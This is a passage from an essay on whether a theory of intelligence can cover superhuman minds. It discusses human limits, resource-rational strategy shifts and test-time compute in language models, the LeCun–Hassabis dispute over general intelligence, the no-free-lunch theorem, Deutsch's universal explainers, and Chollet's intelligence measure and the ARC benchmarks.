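If behaviour depends on limits, machines with different limits from ours should think differently. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces many features of human intelligence to three limits that machines need not share.

One limit is time. A human life provides less than a million hours of experience, and people must learn some things much faster, such as how to avoid tigers, because each encounter could kill them. They therefore need built-in assumptions that let them learn from a few examples, while the builders of a machine can often give it more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk without a break for over 5,000 years to produce that many words.

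People also have only one brain each, with a fixed capacity, so they divide problems into subgoals and reuse old solutions. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Researchers have used powerful computers to show that 20 moves are always enough, but those shorter solutions have so little structure that Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table. Go experts have likewise found some AI systems' moves alien because they could not see what subgoal the moves served.

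The third limit is communication. Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, and Griffiths sees language, teaching and scientific journals partly as ways to get around this limit. Engineers can directly copy what one machine has learned to another, so machines might not need teaching.

Griffiths concludes that systems without these limits may have a "different flavor of intelligence". This is an argument for separate regimes, but it relies on a single principle, since each kind of mind is adapted to its own problems and resources. It supports pluralism about mechanisms more than pluralism about principles.

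The argument also depends on machines escaping the limits. Griffiths accepts that some machines have to learn from little data, for example in cosmology or when adapting to a new user. A machine can do without subgoals only on problems small enough to plan to the end. Because of the combinatorial explosion, a superhuman mind would probably still need subgoals on larger problems, though perhaps not ones people would recognise.

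### When the best strategy changes abruptly

In the two-action example above, more resources gradually improve the agent's choices. In other cases, a small change in resources makes a completely different strategy best. Suppose that a machine using Russell and Subramanian's three methods has no deadline, but its score drops by a fixed amount for every second it runs. At 0.09 a second, the slow method scores 0.7 − 7 × 0.09 = 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the medium method and 0.02 for the fast one. At 0.11 a second, they score −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02. A machine that has to use one of them should therefore switch from the slowest to the fastest, skipping the medium method. The numbers in this example make the jump unusually neat, but behaviour can change sharply whenever one method overtakes another as the best, even if the machine's score hardly changes.

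Tottori and Kobayashi (2025) analyse a more realistic switch in *Theoretical Analysis of Resource-Induced Phase Transitions in Estimation Strategies*. In their model, an organism tracks something that keeps changing, as a predator might track its prey. It receives a noisy signal at each moment and can combine this with a memory of earlier signals, but updating the memory takes energy. Below a certain level of available energy, the best strategy is to rely only on the current signal. Above that level, the best strategy switches abruptly to making substantial use of memory. *Resource Limitations induce Phase Transitions in Biological Information Processing* (2024) had already reported such jumps.

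The jump happens because a useful memory needs two settings at once. One controls how strongly new signals enter the memory, and the other keeps internal noise from making the memory drift. The best value of the first setting rose smoothly from zero when Tottori and Kobayashi held the second fixed, but when they optimised both, a good combination appeared suddenly, some way from zero.

The threshold depends on energy only through a ratio, the available energy divided by the product of the memory's energy demand and its internal noise. Doubling both the energy and the noise leaves an organism in the same position relative to the threshold, whatever it is made of. The same equation describes behaviour on both sides of the threshold, but a biologist who had studied only organisms below it and did not know the equation would have no reason to expect the change in behaviour above it. Anyone who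 extrapolates from human behaviour to superhuman minds could miss a similar change.

Some evidence suggests that people make a related switch. In experiments that Tottori and Kobayashi cite, people used memory when a signal was moderately unreliable, but not when it was very clear or very poor, a pattern the model also predicts. The experiments do not show that people switch strategies when they have more energy.

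Behaviour can also change suddenly within the β framework. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) describes an agent with two tasks. As β falls, three actions suddenly become equally likely at about 1/β = 0.55. This agent's prior also adapts to its limits, whereas the prior in the two-action example stayed fixed.

A fast enough machine may not need a new design for every deadline. Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, its answer at any moment is at least as good as the one a specialised program would have reached by then on the original machine. With the three methods above, it would have a result worth 0.7 in under 3 seconds, while the original machine needed 7. But someone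 must first find the specialised programs that the universal program runs.

### Language models on a budget

Many language models can now work longer on a problem by writing out more steps before answering, and researchers can count the tokens this takes. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared ways of using this extra computation in eight open models, which together generated over 30 billion tokens. No method was always best, because the right choice depended on the difficulty of the problem, the type of model and the amount of computation available.

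Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, investigated whether models choose a suitable method without help. Each of their 3,000 puzzles was like finding which two of several switches control a light. The model was given the logical rule linking the two switches to the light, along with records of which switches were on and whether the light was lit. It could test one pair of switches at a time against all the records, or go through the records one by one and cross out every pair that didn't fit. The four models mostly tested pairs in turn when there were 3 switches (3 pairs), but moved towards crossing out when there were 16 (120 pairs). Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge even if nobody explicitly rewards a model for saving effort.

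Under a rule that the light came on only if exactly one of its two switches was on, the DeepSeek models crossed out pairs less often, and the Qwen models almost never did. Hu and colleagues argue that crossing out is less efficient under this rule. Suppose 8 of the 16 switches are on. If the light needs both of its switches on, a lit light leaves just 28 possible pairs. Under the "exactly one" rule, a record leaves 64 pairs if the light is lit and 56 if it isn't. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that keeping track of many pairs is hard for the models, and Hu and colleagues infer that difficulty from the choices they are trying to explain.

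A different test produced much worse results. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each exam set a single token budget for all its questions and showed how many points each was worth. A sensible candidate would start with questions that offer many points for little work and abandon any that take too long. The models largely worked through the questions in the order they appeared (the correlation between the two orders was 0.68), and the points made almost no difference. The five models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. The other two, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, reached only 23% and 29% of the questions in the longest exams. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but the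 points still had little effect.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because choosing a method for one problem is a different skill from dividing effort among several. Training may explain the difference. If a model was trained mostly on one question at a time, finishing the current question would have been a good strategy.

### Can any behaviour count as rational?

Explanations like that one are easy to produce, because a theorist can adjust the resources that thinking is assumed to use, or the environment the mind is assumed to be adapted to, until seemingly wasteful behaviour looks optimal. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raise this objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They warn that assuming a different constraint for each ability, such as time for decisions and storage for memory, may lead to "just-so" theorizing. They would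 prefer to apply one constraint to every ability, a limit on how much information a system can carry.

*What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) shows how the problem can arise. People in one experiment planned less than the resource-rational strategy recommends, and the paper infers that they experience an additional cost that its models do not yet capture. They may well, since planning can be tiring. But if theorists can add a cost whenever people think less than the theory predicts, and a benefit whenever they think more, no amount of thinking could count against the theory.

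Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should measure mental costs independently or test them in later experiments, and should judge a model by its success on phenomena it was not designed to explain. They cite a study that predicted how many items people would choose to memorise from their working memory capacity, the penalty for a mistake and the time needed to look an item up. They reject the proposal to use a single constraint because a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory. They also admit that mental costs are still difficult to measure, which can make resource-rational models hard to refute in practice.

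One result comes close to what the critics want. Lieder and colleagues used an automatic method to search for the resource-rational way to choose between gambles when little is at stake and one outcome is much more likely than the rest. The heuristic it found, which was new to researchers, is to check only what each gamble pays in the most likely case and take the first that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this heuristic in the situations where it is optimal. Because the prediction came before the experiment, this is better evidence than a cost added to a model after the behaviour is known.

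The objection is weaker against tests on machines, because researchers can set the limits. Fan and colleagues chose the token budget and the points and told the models both, so the researchers did not have to guess at hidden limits. A superhuman machine could be given the same kind of test. Faster hardware alone would not guarantee a good result, since the machine would also need a program close to the best one for that hardware.

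## Whether human intelligence is general at all: LeCun, Hassabis and Deutsch

The theories described so far treat human intelligence as one case of something broader. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". If LeCun is right, human minds are specialised, and a theory modelled on them may be a poor guide to superhuman machines. The physicist David Deutsch holds nearly the opposite view, that people can already understand anything that any mind could.

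### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun dislikes the term "general intelligence" because researchers use it to mean human-level intelligence, and he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. His main example is chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He says people play it badly compared with machines because they are too slow and have too little memory to search through the possible moves. In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he also points out that many animals are better than people at certain tasks. He thinks people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems outside their range. He had said much the same in an earlier talk at Columbia University, where he proposed the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's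 Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*.

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He calls a system "general" if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, can carry out any computation with enough time and memory, and Hassabis thinks brains and today's large AI models are both approximately Turing machines. He also finds it amazing that people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

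LeCun and Hassabis disagree mainly about which facts should count. LeCun judges a mind by what it can do with the memory and time it has, and Hassabis by what it could do with as much of both as it needed. Chess can support both views. Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best human player ever, would lose to a program on an ordinary laptop, which fits LeCun's view, but he could also learn rummy in an evening, which fits Hassabis's.

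Chess is also a weak argument against generality because it shows that people lack skill at one game, not that their intelligence lacks breadth. Tasks that people cannot learn at all would support LeCun better, but these are harder to find than one might expect. Echolocation is a standard example of something bats can do and people can't, yet some blind people have taught themselves to detect walls and parked cars by clicking their tongues, though much less precisely than bats do.

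One can also test the claim that people cannot imagine the problems outside their range. Suppose a machine shuffles the pixels in every photograph in the same way, so that the top left pixel, for example, always moves to the same place near the middle. The shuffled pictures would look like static to a person, who would have great trouble learning to tell cats from dogs in them. A simple program that treats the pixels as a list, without information about which ones are neighbours, would do exactly as well on the shuffled pictures as on the originals. Human vision is therefore specialised, as LeCun says. But people can still describe the problem, and a programmer with enough shuffled pictures could work out which pixels tend to match and use that to put them back in order.

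### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors set out the case against generality in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people very good at adapting within the range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this range for the full range of possible tasks. They return to Carlsen, who has taken human adaptation to chess the furthest. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better.

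LeCun and his co-authors want researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure a system by how quickly it acquires new skills. If two systems start with no knowledge of a task and one reaches a professional standard in a day while the other takes a month, the first is closer to SAI, at least on that task. They leave the definition of "useful" to a separate debate.

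The definition requires much more breadth than the surrounding argument suggests. People can do carpentry, diagnose illnesses, write comic verse and calm a frightened horse, so a system that could learn to beat them at any such task would be general by most people's standards. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" because the list still leaves out nearly all possible tasks. They disagree with Hassabis partly about this word, but they also deny that human brains could learn everything computable, even with enough time and resources.

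Much of the evidence that Goldfeder and colleagues present concerns the advantages of specialists. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of how proteins fold, and attribute its success to training and design choices made for that task. They also cite "negative transfer", in which a network that learns several tasks gets worse at some of them because the tasks compete for its capacity. Similarly, ecologists find that a species with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a machine that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

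Their one exception is that the machine might match the specialists if it became specialised internally, for example by sending each task to a different part of its network, as some large AI models already do. But this exception removes much of the disagreement, because Hassabis could reasonably call a machine with a thousand specialised parts, and the ability to add more, a general one. A person's brain also has separate areas for sight and speech.

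They also argue that a system has finite energy, so the share it can give each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. With 1,000 hours of training, for example, it could give 100 hours to each of ten tasks but only 3.6 seconds to each of a million. But how many tasks a system can learn with fixed resources depends on how much the tasks have in common. The argument would be decisive if they had nothing in common, but a child who learns to add can then do more sums than anyone could list, without having practised each one.

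Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that people can handle only a minute fraction of possible problems. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible pictures made of 100 dots that are each black or white. A rule for sorting these pictures into two piles has to assign each one to a pile. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so learning one means memorising about 10^30 separate answers. A brain that could store 10^18 bits, a generous figure, would have about a trillionth of the space needed for a single rule. A machine with the memory of a billion such brains would not have enough room either. By this standard no physical mind is even close to general, so the argument does not distinguish people from superhuman machines.

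### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun said on the podcast that there are many mathematical arguments against general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which Hassabis also mentioned in his reply. It is a family of results that the researcher David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. The simplest version is that no learning method is better than any other when we average over every possible problem.

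The smallest interesting case has three inputs, each with a value of 0 or 1. Suppose a walker finds three kinds of berry and writes 1 for edible and 0 for poisonous. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, each of which is a function from the three inputs to {0, 1}. The walker learns about the first two berries by watching birds eat them, then has to predict the third. One rule is to assume that the third berry is like the second, and a perverse alternative is to assume the opposite.

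| First berry | Second berry | Third berry | "Same as the second" | "Opposite of the second" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four cases out of eight. No rule can do better, because whatever the walker learns about the first two berries, two of the eight possibilities remain, and they differ on the third. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalize this count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n inputs, k possible values and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions still fit the evidence, and each possible value for the next input occurs in k^(n−m−1) of them. Here n is 3, k is 2 and m is 2, so two functions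 remain and each value occurs in one. More evidence doesn't help, because every combination of values for the unseen inputs is still possible.

This result is more limited than it may seem, because it gives every possible sequence of outcomes the same weight. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of three bowls of oatmeal on three mornings, each either tasty or not. Any method of predicting all three gets everything right in one of the eight possible sequences, makes one mistake in three of them, makes two mistakes in another three, and gets everything wrong in the remaining one, for an average error rate of one half. But anyone who believed that all eight were equally likely would already believe that Monday's and Tuesday's breakfasts revealed nothing about Wednesday's. The average therefore assumes a world in which nobody can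 learn, where all methods are, unsurprisingly, equally useless.

Wolpert defended the equal weights by arguing that a different weighting could favour one method as easily as another. He concluded that anyone who thinks the real weights favour their method has to show it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights are an assumption too, and that Wolpert gave no good reason to accept them.

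Different probabilities give a very different result in the walker's case. Suppose the three berries come from one bush, where berries are usually all edible or all poisonous. Give "all edible" and "all poisonous" a probability of 0.4 each, and divide the remaining 0.2 equally among the other six possibilities. "Same as the second" is then right about 87% of the time and "opposite of the second" about 13%.

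Most researchers who defend general learning appeal to the structure of the real world. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call the equal weighting absurd for any real situation because our world is "massively structured". Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks have built-in preferences that suit it. The theorem rules out a mind that does well on all possible problems, but not one that does well on every problem with the kinds of pattern that occur in this universe, which may be all that Hassabis needs.

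Something does survive without any averaging. For every method of learning, there is some situation in which it fails and another method succeeds. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), by the philosopher Gordon Belot, collects results of this type for learners that predict a stream of 0s and 1s. The basic idea takes only a few steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the next digit from the digits so far.
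2. Write a second program that runs the first, sees what it is about to predict, and outputs the other digit.
3. Let the second program produce the sequence. The first program is now wrong every time.
4. A third program that runs the first and predicts the opposite is right every time.

A superhuman machine is as vulnerable to this as a simple one if its predictions come from a program that somebody else could run. Berries and oatmeal do not behave like the second program, but a rival might. Someone with a copy of the machine and a faster computer could predict each of its moves in rock, paper, scissors and win every round. A superhuman mind among others of its kind could regularly face the awkward case in the theorem.

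### Where useful assumptions come from

A learner can't get all its assumptions from experience, because learning how to learn also requires an assumption. The walker has seen many bushes, and the berries on each one matched, so she expects the berries on the next bush to match too. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem also applies at this level. If every possible series of bushes has the same weight, a long run of matching bushes is no evidence about the next one.

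The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which inherits a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures face one number, and only those that respond with that same number survive. After three days, every survivor has the right response to the three numbers so far. If the original population contained every possible set of responses in equal proportions, only one in nineteen survivors will respond correctly to a new number on the fourth day. That is the rate expected by chance, so three days of selection did nothing to prepare the population for the new number.

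Real populations start out biased toward simple mechanisms, because molecules form these more readily than complicated ones. A creature that copies whatever number it receives needs only a simple mechanism, so such creatures would be common from the start and would soon take over. This fits Goertzel's idea that minds resemble their worlds. It also implies that experience alone did not produce the resemblance, because physics had already made some kinds of creature more likely than others.

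Ebtekar and colleagues do not claim to have found the one correct set of assumptions. They start instead from what a learner can already get hold of, including its own code, its stored data and anything it can look up, which they call its information vantage point. They then take Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which favours short programs, and let those programs use everything at the vantage point. A long text such as *Hamlet* counts as simple for a learner with internet access, because a few words are enough to find it. They prove that

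L(ideal) − L(rival) ≤ I + c

where L is a predictor's total error in bits, I is the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point doesn't, and c is a constant that depends only on the choice of reference computer. Take 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The ideal predictor can only give each result a probability of one half, so its error is about 1,000 bits. A rival with an error of zero must have had the results in its code, and those results are 1,000 bits of information. Nobody can write such a rival before the tosses except by luck.

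The result limits how much better one mind can predict than another. A superhuman mind that knew only what we know could beat us at prediction by reasoning better, but it couldn't do much better than the ideal predictor without information that we don't have. This limit is very high because the ideal predictor has unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, in theory, unlimited computing might even have let Plato discover the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The theorem covers only prediction, so it doesn't rule out the permanent mistakes that AIXI can make when it starts from a bad assumption.

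### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he writes that a computer program could in principle imitate, in any level of detail, anything that the laws of physics require objects to do. That includes whatever an alien or a superhuman machine does when it thinks. A human brain is a universal computer, because a person can follow any program one instruction at a time and write down the intermediate results. So no other mind can carry out a computation that people can't, although it may be faster, have a larger memory or know more.

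*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He answers that if the only problem is our speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries.

If Deutsch is right, one theory would cover every mind that can explain things at all, and a superhuman machine would be a faster and better-informed version of a person. This claim about understanding is far stronger than Hassabis's claim about what an architecture, including an AI model's, could learn.

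The doubtful step in Deutsch's argument is the one from computing to understanding. Someone who works through a chess program by hand will eventually produce an excellent move, but may have no idea why it is good. The argument from universal computers shows that a person could imitate a superhuman mind in this way. Deutsch also needs the claim that the person could come to understand what that mind understands.

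That claim has to rest on the program the brain runs, because the hardware is not special. An old laptop is also a universal computer if someone keeps adding memory, yet it will never explain anything if it runs only a chess program. Deutsch agrees that the difference is in the software. But his view is a conjecture, because no theorem about computers shows that the human program can produce every possible explanation, and he writes that nobody is close to knowing how brains do what they do.

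There is some evidence that human intelligence is general. Our ancestors made stone tools, and we have since explained how stars work and how electrons behave, though this knowledge would not have helped our ancestors hunt. No other animal has done anything like this, and so far people have kept finding new explanations. A mind with a narrow range would probably have reached its limits by now, though one with a wide but finite range might not have.

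On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked whether people who cannot manage fairly simple reading tasks disprove the theory, since they presumably could not explain quantum computing either. Deutsch answered that severe brain damage can be a hardware fault, but that when 24% of a population fails at something, the cause must be software, meaning what those people have or haven't learned. This is a poor inference, because a common limit can still be physical. In many countries more than a quarter of adults are short-sighted, mostly because of the shape of their eyes. Deutsch may be right about reading, which most people can learn with good teaching, but the percentage doesn't show that.

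### Equal in principle, unequal in practice

Even if Deutsch is right about understanding, two minds that can in principle understand the same things may still differ enormously in what they will ever do. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection by comparing minds to computers. All universal computers can run the same programs given unlimited memory and time, but no real computer has either, and a home computer from the 1980s is far less capable than a data centre. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about brains in their reply to Hassabis.

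Suppose a file is locked with a 100-bit key and can be opened only by trying keys one at a time. There are 2^100 possible keys, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that tries 10^18 keys a second needs about 1.27 × 10^12 seconds, or roughly 40,000 years, to try them all. A second machine that runs the same program a million times faster needs about two weeks. A theorist who considers only what can be computed will find no difference between the machines, even though only the faster one can be expected to open the file in a practical amount of time.

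The faster machine soon runs into the same combinatorial explosion, since a 120-bit key would take it about 42,000 years. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that worst-case planning becomes intractable in a similar way.

A better method can matter more than a faster machine. Suppose someone discovers a way to solve a problem of size 100 in 100³ steps, or one million, instead of 2^100. A person doing one step a second would finish in less than twelve days, long before a machine that tried every possibility. This favours Deutsch, because a method is a piece of knowledge, and people can learn methods they would never have discovered. If a superhuman mind's main advantage was better methods, it could teach them to us and much of its lead would disappear.

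But somebody has to find the method first, and that may take most of the work. Some problems may have no short method. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than people do could also produce new methods faster than anyone could study them. People would then fall further behind, even though they could understand each method.

### Tools and added hardware

Deutsch replies that people don't have to rely on their brains alone, just as the owner of a slow machine can buy a fast one. People already use telescopes, libraries and computers, and it would be odd to judge how well we understand the weather by what a meteorologist can work out in her head.

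Tools help only with the work that people can hand over. Suppose a person spends 100 hours on a research project, 10 of them deciding what to try and making sense of the results, and the other 90 calculating. A perfect calculator would cut the total to 10 hours. A mind that did everything a thousand times faster than an unaided person would finish in 6 minutes without a calculator, so the tool would cut the person's disadvantage from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. But if the faster mind used a calculator too, it would need only 36 seconds, and the gap would be a thousandfold again.

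To close the gap, people would have to speed up thinking itself. Deutsch accepts this, and would add hardware to the brain if necessary. Nothing in physics seems to forbid it. But this changes the claim from one about what people can understand to one about what they could understand after somebody rebuilt them. A chimpanzee might also come to understand quantum theory if an engineer gave it more memory and a human mind's software. Deutsch would answer that people need only the memory, because they already have the software, so the argument again depends on the conjecture about the human program.

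It is also unclear whether a group can understand something that none of its members does. A person who read 240 pages a day for 60 years would finish about 5 million pages. An explanation ten times as long would be too much for one person to read in a lifetime, but a team of ten or twenty could divide it up and check every page, with each member understanding a part. The theory of computation cannot settle whether the team would then understand the explanation in the way that one person understands why the sky is blue. A shorter version might exist, as many long arguments in the history of science were later reduced to a few pages, but nobody can guarantee one in every case.

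### Consequences for superhuman minds

LeCun's reasons for his view could support a general theory of intelligence, although the view is usually taken as an argument against one. Every physical mind has finite memory, needs assumptions and uses resources to search, so a theory built on these limits would cover a superhuman machine as well as a person. LeCun does reject using the human list of abilities as the standard. Measuring speed of adaptation instead avoids that mistake, and it is close to the rate of learning that Wang uses to tell intelligence from skill. It is unlikely to give a single ranking, though, since a machine might learn to design proteins in an hour and need a year to learn to fold shirts.

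The no-free-lunch theorem means that a theory of all minds has to include a description of the world. Like Goertzel's correspondence principle, this suggests that a superhuman machine in our universe would share some of our assumptions, such as that nearby things tend to be alike and that physics will be the same tomorrow as today. The theorem also implies that the machine will have blind spots, but it doesn't show where they would be or whether people would be more likely than the machine to notice them.

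Deutsch's conjecture would give us one theory of what can be understood, with no boundary at the human level. It would not cover how long anything takes, so we would also need something like the resource-rational theories, in which a change in speed or memory can change the best way to think. The conjecture can be checked, because it implies that people can eventually learn whatever a superhuman mind discovers, given good teaching and good tools. It would count against Deutsch if a machine kept making correct predictions from a theory that it could state in full, and generations of able people failed to understand that theory. He could always reply that people need more time, but this would become less convincing with each generation.

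## Chollet's measure: a yardstick built on human priors

Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge a machine by how quickly it learns new skills. Chollet had already put a similar idea into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks. He argues that measuring this requires first choosing a range of tasks, and that the sensible choice is the range people can learn. His argument is the clearest case for tying a theory of intelligence to human scope.

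Chollet objects that developers can raise a program's score on ordinary tests without making it more intelligent, either by writing the answers into it or by giving it endless data. With enough recorded play, a program could master any video game just by storing situations with a good response to each and looking up the nearest match to each new situation. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

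### How the formula works

In Chollet's set-up, a system practises a task and then produces a fixed program, which faces new situations from the same task. The fixed program has skill, but only the system that produced it can be intelligent. The system's intelligence over a scope is

I = the average, over all tasks T in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

Here θ is the skill required at the task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is one possible course of practice (a curriculum), and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that sometimes fails gets a lower score.

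The other three terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and R the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | x) is the number of bits still needed to produce S when x is available. Then

GD = H(S | R, the system at the start) / H(S)

P = (H(S) − H(S | the system at the start)) / H(S)

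E = Σ (H(S | the system now) − H(S | the system now, new data)) / H(S), summed over the steps of practice

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest behaviour that worked in training falls well short afterwards. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, each labelled true or false. In training, a system is given −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). It then has to label −0.1, for which the correct answer is true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits the first two points and fails on the third. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than summarising the past. The example is weak support for that conclusion, though, because if the third label had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

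Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains. Only relevant information counts, so knowing French history barely lowers a language model's score on a puzzle about coloured squares. Experience is the relevant information available to the system in each new piece of data, whether or not the system takes it in. Information that the system misses counts again the next time it appears.

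Suppose that S is 1,000 bits long, and that two systems each start with 200 of those bits and end with the same score. The first learns from ten examples, each of which offers 80 new bits, and it absorbs them all. The second needs a million examples. It retains so little of each one that the next still offers it 40 bits on average. A third system has S built in. Setting ω and θ to 1, and assuming that all three always succeed:

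| System | Examples | P | E | GD | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 40,000 | 0.5 | about 0.0000125 |
| Preprogrammed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill would rank all three equal, while Chollet's measure puts the fast learner 40,000 times above the slow one. The example probably gives the slow learner too high a score, because the shortest program that fits a million examples would probably be close to S, which would lower the learner's GD. The number of examples affects the score only through the information they contain. If the fast learner were also given the other 999,990 examples, its E would still be 0.8, since they would contain nothing new to it.

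Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because H, like K in Legg and Hutter's measure, is uncomputable and depends on the choice of programming language. Chollet hoped for computable approximations, and in the meantime he designed a test that holds priors and experience roughly constant so that the tester can compare skill directly.

### The argument for a human frame of reference

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If researchers tested many people at running, swimming and throwing, the results would correlate, much as scores on mental tests do, and would yield a general factor. Even a very fit person couldn't handle every physical task, since nobody can survive unprotected on the surface of Venus. Still, human bodies are far more adaptable than life on the savanna required, and people have climbed Everest. He thinks the mind is also highly specialised relative to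 everything possible, though its abilities are broad given its origins.

In one of his examples, people are good at quickly finding a short route through a few points on a map by eye. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look similar, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

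Chollet takes the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to think that human priors are the source of human learning ability, not a defect in it. He therefore argues that a fair comparison between two systems needs a range of tasks that both can learn, a level of skill that both can reach, and similar priors. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank every agent on one absolute scale, and calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary".

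For the priors, Chollet turns to developmental psychology and the theory of core knowledge, which lists what infants seem to assume before they have learned much:

- objects hold together, persist when hidden, and affect each other by contact;
- some things are agents, which pursue goals;
- small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted;
- space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

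A test that relies only on core knowledge priors should not favour either people or machines that have them. It should not require words, arrows or chess, because people have to learn those. Chollet notes that other species, especially primates, share most of this core knowledge, so the priors are less specifically human than the tasks.

Chollet argues that a human-centred frame is necessary partly for practical reasons. He writes that human-relevant tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully approach "at this time", and he accepts that machines could have a broader scope than people or learn more efficiently within ours, so his position is compatible with using other measures later.

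### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair with a "before" and an "after". The test-taker then sees a new "before" and has to draw its "after", square by square. Every puzzle has its own rule. In one, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand, because if a program had generated them, anyone who worked out how it operated could solve them all.

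The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Chollet gave them to three people with high IQs, and at least one of the three solved each puzzle. He saw no way for the machine learning of 2019 to approach it. According to ARC Prize, which now runs the tests and a yearly competition, the best score rose only from 20% at the start to 34% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then reached 88% in December 2024, at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle, although most of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel.

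The second version, from 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder. *ARC-AGI-2* describes it as a finer measure of abstract reasoning at higher levels, with much more testing on people. The organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. That year's first prize went to a system that scored 24.03%, at about $0.20 a puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Four teams passed the 85% target in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first, with 91.25% on the private puzzles.

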